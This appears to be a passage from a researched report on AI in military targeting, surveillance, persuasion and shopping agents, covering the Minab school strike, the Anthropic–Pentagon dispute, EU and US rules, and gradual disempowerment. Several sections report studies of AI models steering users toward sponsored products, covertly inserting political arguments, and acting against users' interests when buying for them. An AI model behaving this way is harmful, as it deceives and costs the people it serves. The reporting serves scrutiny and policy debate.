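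*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference when people could not check the evidence again. The researchers reminded the 135 participants in their first experiment that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

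Human advisers can influence people as much as machines can. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. About half changed their choice after advice to minimise total deaths, whether it came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. A second officer who hears the first one's opinion before forming his own may therefore add little to the decision.

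Overriding a machine's correct judgment can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Better software can still reduce mistakes overall. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch half, leaving five mistakes. If better software gets only two wrong but reviewers grow complacent and catch a quarter, 1.5 remain. But if the army then attacks five times as many targets, it makes 7.5 mistakes instead of five.

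### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, at least one Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

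The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In May the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

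Satellite images also show that the school, which stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had once been inside the base's perimeter. By 2016, a wall separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

The explanation of how the Iranian primary school became a target comes largely from unnamed officials. Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

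CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

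Accounts of AI's role centre on Maven. Officials said some Central Command staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

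These accounts suggest two different failures. Commanders who saw a warning and ignored it were in too much of a hurry, rather than too trusting of the software. Staff who assumed that Maven would alert them to a problem, and were reassured by the lack of an alert, showed automation bias by omission, a form that Kahn's experiment could not measure. Both failures may have happened, to different people or with different programs.

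This does not mean that AI caused the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's investigation, but headlines like this one go further than the findings, which also include staffing cuts. Planners can make the same kind of error without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after officials used databases that did not show the embassy's new location. AI may have made such an error more likely in Minab by helping commanders attack more than 1,000 targets in a day. But a planner who checked the target against a recent satellite picture would probably have seen a school.

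Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The UN investigators, whose findings are not court verdicts, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

The military was also slow to learn from the strike. CNN's sources said that, as of early July, nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review that almost always follows a notable strike. Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers still choosing targets in Iran. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

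### The vehicle in Barisha

The link between a particular AI detection and reported civilian deaths is more direct in one earlier strike, the attack on a vehicle that Maven detected during the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres from the vehicle. Shabibi reports that the survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

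After rejecting Barakat's claim, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. If her account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander misjudged who was in it. But without the detection he might never have attacked it. Nobody has published what other information he had, or how long he took to decide.

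### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven

Maven reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

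| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect deadlier ones. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could be chance. With so few strikes, a difference of that size would arise about one time in four even if the risk had stayed the same.

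US operations changed in other ways around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Strikes were also already increasing. Purkiss (2018) reported that the United States launched at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total. Nearly all of that year came before Maven.

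The early software may also have been too inaccurate to have much effect. Manson reports that its first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10 per cent, though those figures are not specific to Somalia. If the special forces who disconnected the software in Somalia left it off for long, it can have contributed little to the rise in deaths.

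The Intercept acknowledges most of these problems. It says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It also finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge to people who say it did, but the same secrecy would hide a benefit. The figures therefore do not show whether Maven endangered or protected civilians in Somalia.

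### The argument that AI protects civilians

Supporters of military AI compare it with what people do without it. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had taken off without the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. A headquarters had both the list and the target's coordinates, but its staff did not notice that they matched. Software could check every target against the list in a fraction of a second and block a strike on any match until someone resolved the problem. It could not protect a hospital or school that was missing from the list or still recorded as a military building.

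AI might also identify people and vehicles better. In August 2021 American analysts in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker, for an Islamic State bomber. The missile strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Software that searched all the available video might have shown where the driver had been, or detected the children before the missile hit. Maven can spot what human screeners miss, but this can save civilians only if someone uses it to look for them, and in Barisha it led to another target.

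Tired analysts make mistakes, and software can analyze the twelfth hour of video as thoroughly as the first. It can also free people to investigate doubtful cases. How much this helps depends on how an army uses the time saved. The team in the US Army's Maven exercises had 20 people, and Army leaders hope for 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people divided up that many targets, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

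The legal argument is that AI does not change who is responsible. Commanders must take feasible precautions to verify a target whatever tools they use, and digital records could make it easier to show who saw a warning and who ignored it. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Responsibility deters carelessness only if someone investigates and publishes the result. In the case of Minab, that had not happened eight months later.

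### The records that could settle the dispute

Armed forces could test these claims with records they already hold or could easily keep. For each strike, investigators would need to know whether software proposed the target, how old the supporting intelligence was, how long each reviewer spent on the decision and which warnings appeared. They would also need the proposals that reviewers rejected, since a reviewer who has never rejected one may not be checking. People outside the unit that carried out the strike should count the casualties, using accounts from local witnesses as well as drone video.

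The fairest test would compare strikes on similar targets, under the same rules of engagement, with and without AI. An army could run one by introducing a new system in some units a few months before others. If the software reduced the share of strikes that harmed civilians from 20 to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 900 strikes in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 217 strikes in Somalia were far too few, but the United States hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days.

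Investigators would also have to count the strikes that happened only because of the software. If an army carries out 200 strikes instead of 100, and the share that harm civilians falls from 20% to 15%, the number of strikes that harm civilians still rises from 20 to 30. The military could then truthfully say that its targeting had become more accurate, even as Airwars correctly reported that more civilians were dying.

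Armies could test reviewers with a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. In an exercise, instructors could add schools and farm vehicles to a queue of proposed targets, then vary the time and information reviewers have. The share that reviewers caught would show how much protection their approval provides.

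## Who can set limits

Armed forces can mostly decide for themselves whether to run such tests and how to use AI, unless someone else restricts them. A supplier can prohibit certain uses in its contract, a legislature can ban them, and states can agree on limits by treaty. The hardest test of supplier restrictions was a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### What Anthropic refused

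Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on an internal platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", according to Deutscher's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

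Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, gives a different kind of reason for each prohibition. He opposes mass domestic surveillance on principle and argues that some of it, such as the government's purchase of commercial data about Americans, is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly practical. He thinks such weapons may prove critical to national defence but that today's models are too unreliable to run them.

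The next day President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The United States attacked Iran a day later, while Claude was still part of Maven. Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions covered target lists that officers had to approve.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition, so that troops would not lose it during a war.

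### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon had claimed the company kept back-door access to Claude after delivering it, but officials conceded during the case that it had none. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising the government's views, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She struck down one of the designations and blocked Trump's ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. It did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech, as Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against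 Anthropic*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. The court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It did not treat the lack of a back door as decisive, because Anthropic can change Claude's behaviour in each new version it trains.

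Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, while the appeals court thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, argued that the law was meant to address sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the company's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and being labelled a security threat.

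Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force.

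### Who should decide

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know that software will work during an operation. The appeals court took this concern seriously and wrote of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

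Amodei agrees that the military should make operational decisions. He says Anthropic's exceptions concern broad types of use, and that the company has never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon disputes this, and one of its officials cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive mission. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

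The Pentagon's need for reliable software is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. Anthropic is well placed to judge whether its model is reliable enough for a weapon, but it has no special authority over how much surveillance Americans should accept. Congress could settle that question, and Amodei himself argues that the law is out of date.

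The dispute also shows that one supplier can prevent little on its own. The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI within a day of Amodei's refusal. Project Maven continued after Google withdrew, and Israel's Unit 8200 moved its archive of Palestinian calls before Microsoft cut off its services. A refusal can delay a customer and draw public attention, but it prevents the use only if no other capable supplier will help.

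### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But its contract allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement | Allowed by both |
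|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Lawful surveillance of foreigners abroad |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Proposing targets for a person to approve |

OpenAI added the wording on purchased data on 2 March, after the agreement was announced. It addresses the gap in the law that Amodei had complained about, and on this point it is more specific than Anthropic's published prohibition. But it covers only "deliberate" tracking, so an agency might argue that it had collected Americans' data incidentally while looking for foreigners. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

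The weapons clause is weaker than it looks, because it applies only where another rule requires human control, and American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI relies more on running its models only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices, which it argues keeps them from powering fully autonomous weapons. The cloud-only limit is an obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link, but not for a system that picks targets at headquarters and sends them to a weapon.

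OpenAI says it can check compliance through its monitoring software and staff with security clearance, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. It also says later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits. The published clause partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's weapons directive but none for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when human control is required. The Intercept (2026) objects that the public has no proof that the safeguards work. OpenAI's staff may be able to see violations that outsiders cannot, but their employer would lose a customer by reporting them.

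### The EU's bans and their exceptions

A law can bind every supplier at once. The European Union's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits AI that distorts people's behaviour by using manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. National authorities enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

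The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what critics object to. A companion app that keeps a user for another minute and a half by hinting at a secret is manipulative, but a regulator would struggle to show that the delay significantly harmed her. The Act's preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The preamble also describes significant harm mainly as harm to health or finances, so a chatbot that changed someone's vote without their noticing might not meet the requirement either. The Act classifies AI meant to influence elections as "high-risk", which means it is subject to duties such as testing and documentation rather than a ban.

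Several other bans concern biometrics and policing:

- Nobody may build a face recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- Nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work.
- Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits.
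- Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes.

Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority before they use live face recognition under one of the exceptions. They can search recorded footage under looser rules. A crime forecast can fall outside the ban if it draws on facts linked to criminal activity as well as a profile.

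The Act's largest exception is for AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose a company sells the same live face recognition program to a police force and an intelligence agency. The police may search a crowd only for the listed reasons and usually with prior approval. The agency can search the same crowd without following the Act, as long as it uses the program only for national security. If it lends the program to the police for an ordinary investigation, the Act applies.

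Supporters of the exclusion point out that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. National constitutions, courts and human rights law still apply to the agency. But these controls vary by country, and people can rarely challenge a search they do not know about.

### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, is stricter about personal data. Political advertisements must carry labels that show who paid for them and whether they target particular groups. Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it directly from the person and the person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertisements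 about it. National authorities can fine violators up to 6 per cent of annual turnover.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Both complained that the rules were too complicated to apply and created legal uncertainty. Meta also dropped advertisements about social issues, so charities as well as parties lost a way to reach people. Ending these advertisements prevents abuse of paid targeting on those services more completely than labels would have, but it also takes a tool away from small parties with few followers.

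The regulation does not control how a feed ranks unpaid posts, although that ranking shifted some users' views in the experiment on X. Its limits on personal data protect privacy but would do little to make chatbots less persuasive, because chatbots in the large British study persuaded people almost as well without such data. A party's own chatbot might count as political advertising, because the definition includes in-house campaign work. A foreign government running fake personas would already be breaking the rules and would have no reason to label them.

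The Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to act against the ranking itself, as it has begun to do with TikTok and Meta.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself in 2012 and revised in January 2023. OpenAI's agreement cites the revised version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

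This wording does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who decides where to send a drone, for how long and against what kind of vehicle may have exercised enough judgment, even if software then picks the vehicle. Supporters argue that a rule requiring approval every time would be impractical, since a ship's crew cannot approve each shot against a swarm of incoming missiles.

Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts several types, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected and some supervised defensive systems, such as missile defences. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Software that only proposes targets, as Maven does, is not a weapon, so it can go unreviewed even if officers approve nearly everything it suggests.

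The Pentagon also checks its own compliance. It must tell Congress when it changes the directive but does not need permission. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updated definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. In 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted such negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

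The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Members instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Only then will members decide whether the instrument should be binding.

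Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A commander who launches a drone that will choose its own target hours later may be unable to make either judgment about the person it attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

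Russia says that existing laws already cover autonomous weapons, whatever technology they use, and that states have defence interests to protect. The United States prefers voluntary standards. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both countries are developing such weapons and want to do so without restrictions. China has backed a ban in principle but defined it narrowly. Its 2022 proposal described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so a drone that an operator can switch off could remain legal.

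Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The convention's members have agreed to work on a text, and in 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons. But armies did not yet depend on those lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine already use drones that software steers to their targets.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the states that object, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such agreements can still make a weapon less acceptable and harder to sell, but they do not bind countries that refuse to sign.

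Checking compliance would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change can allow a drone that needed a pilot's approval to attack without it. A treaty could require armies to record who approved each attack, but the armies would also have to let outsiders see those records.

### Why security uses face looser limits

In most of these cases, commercial uses of AI face tighter rules than security uses. Regulators can penalise an advertiser under the AI Act, but the Act does not cover armies or intelligence agencies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the technology, excludes national defence and does not require its members to apply it to national security. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers before the Pentagon asked it to relax them further.

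Policing in Europe is partly an exception. The AI Act's ban on live face recognition in public applies to police but not to shops, where the main limits come from data-protection law. Security agencies also face constitutional limits that companies do not. The *Chatrie* ruling, for example, restricts police searches of phone location records but does not stop app developers from collecting them.

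The difference is larger in enforcement. The European Commission can demand internal documents from TikTok, publish its accusations and impose a fine. No outside body has comparable power over the Pentagon's use of AI. Eight months after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy could exploit a published list of a system's weaknesses. But inspectors with security clearance could examine the records without publishing them, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did with American surveillance programmes.

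Most limits on military AI also concern weapons that act without a person, but in the best documented harms, people approved the targets. If an officer must approve each target, a system may no longer count as an autonomous weapon, even if the officer has only seconds to decide. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the two companies' published terms specify how much time or independent evidence the officer must have.

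## How the harms change as models become more capable

Rules that require a person to approve each decision protect people only while organisations need that person, and more capable AI could reduce that need. It could also increase the harms by making the same analysis cheaper, producing better inferences and arguments, and acting for users instead of advising them.

### Cheaper analysis

An agency that wants to use AI to read a million people's messages must pay to obtain a capable model and to run it. Both costs are falling, but at different rates.

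Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. They put 179 models on one capability scale, using scores from 38 standard tests, and then fitted a simple formula:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computing power, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

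At that rate, and with hardware prices unchanged, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in a year and $3 million in two. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. One Llama family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 (no gain) to 50. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the general trend some support on 4 December 2026 when he wrote that better algorithms explain much of the recent gain in AI abilities, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). If the trend continues, a supplier's refusal will matter less, because more governments could train an adequate model themselves.

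The price of running models has also fallen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold each year. But newer models often use more tokens per task, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Better algorithms contributed a factor of about 3, and cheaper hardware and competition contributed most of the rest.

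If those rates applied to surveillance, the monthly cost of reading a million people's messages would fall from $360,000 to between $3,600 and $14,400 in two years. Some tasks will probably get cheaper more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest band of scores on the science test, compared with 31 in the highest. At the slower rate, the monthly cost would still be about $125,000 after two years.

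Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. Falling prices therefore help more with a fixed task, such as sorting intercepted calls by subject, than in a contest such as an election, where each side wants a better model than its opponent's.

Cheap automated reading also leaves an agency with too few staff to check the results. A search of 10 million people with a test that is 99 per cent accurate wrongly flags about 100,000 of them. If an officer needs two hours to clear each one, the work will occupy about 100 officers for a year, however little the software costs. An agency that skips the checks saves this money but harms the people it wrongly flagged.

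Procurement records could show whether lower costs are changing what agencies do. The clearest signs would be agencies reading everyone's messages rather than choosing whose to read, or small police forces buying searches that only national agencies could once afford.

### Better inferences and arguments

In the British persuasion study, training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points to a conversation's persuasive effect. If better algorithms work like extra computing power and improve at Ho's central rate, equivalent to six times the computing power each year, they would add about 1.2 points a year (1.59 × log₁₀ 6). Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of 2025 would gain 3.2 points. That may be too high for commercial models, among which size made no reliable difference to persuasiveness.

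Training after the initial stage could produce larger jumps in persuasiveness, as it apparently did between the two versions of GPT-4o, which differed by 3.5 points. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies control the pace of AI by adopting common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a limit on loss alone would probably have missed GPT-4o's gain.

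A better argument has no effect on someone who never hears it, but a more skilful assistant may get its argument heard slightly more often. In the stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues found that arguments for a basic income were easier to fit into other conversations than arguments against it. Users whose assistant argued in favour had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned a basic income, compared with 1.8 for the others. A second model also deleted closing paragraphs that forced the subject in. A more skilful assistant might find natural openings where this one failed, but it would still depend on users to bring up something related.

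More capable models do not make up for missing or outdated data. A better model might have detected the error about the school in Minab if it had access to the system where an analyst had recorded the changes, but not if it had only the old entry. Higher accuracy makes a search for rare suspects more useful only if the data contain enough information to identify them, and they may not when an agency is trying to predict crimes.

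Researchers could test this route by repeating the stealth experiment with each new generation of models, with the same issue and the same kind of users. A steady rise in the effect would be a warning, especially if it extended to votes or donations.

### Assistants that act for users

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are assistants that act through their users' accounts. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened Dots on 2 December 2026 to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts.

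To change a user's opinion, a chatbot has to get her attention and overcome her doubts, and the new opinion has to last until she acts on it. An assistant that makes purchases for her can act against her interests without changing her mind. If she asks for a kettle under $40, it can follow her instructions and still buy a sponsor's kettle for $36 instead of an equally good one for $34. She never sees the comparison, so she has no reason to complain. Suppose 10 million users each delegate five purchases a month, and the assistant spends $2 more than necessary on one in ten. Users would lose $10 million a month in total, but only $1 each on average.

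Experiments suggest that AI can steer purchases much more than political opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time with the search engine and 61.2 per cent with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Labelling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce the effect. Many people have only weak preferences between unfamiliar books, so the effect would probably be smaller for a car or a mortgage. The participants also made the final choice themselves, whereas an assistant with a payment card may make it for the user.

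Some models favour a sponsor even when it clearly costs the user money. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave models instructions that set a company's interests against the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast, 83 per cent of the time, recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price.

Sellers can also influence an assistant even if its maker has not biased it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues let AI agents shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices and labels. The agents avoided products with a "sponsored" tag, which protects users from open advertising. But they favoured products that were in the top row or endorsed by the store, and small changes to a product's description could win it a substantial share of sales.

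Users can limit the damage by setting a maximum price, approving each purchase and returning what they don't want, but these checks take up time they hoped to save. Regulators or consumer groups could detect steering by giving the same errand to hundreds of test accounts and comparing what the assistants bought with the best available offer. Political steering would be harder to detect. For example, an assistant that sorts a voter's email could keep a candidate's messages from her without making any argument.

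### Fewer people who can refuse

Surveillance and force have always required the cooperation of many analysts, police officers and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this check without anyone planning it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
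2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI can pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, a company can use its wealth to change the law.
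6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues compare states in this future to countries that live on oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. A government that recruits its police and soldiers from the population also cannot treat people too badly, because those recruits may refuse orders or let others overthrow it. AI that monitors people and controls weapons would weaken both restraints and could help a government stop protests before they grow.

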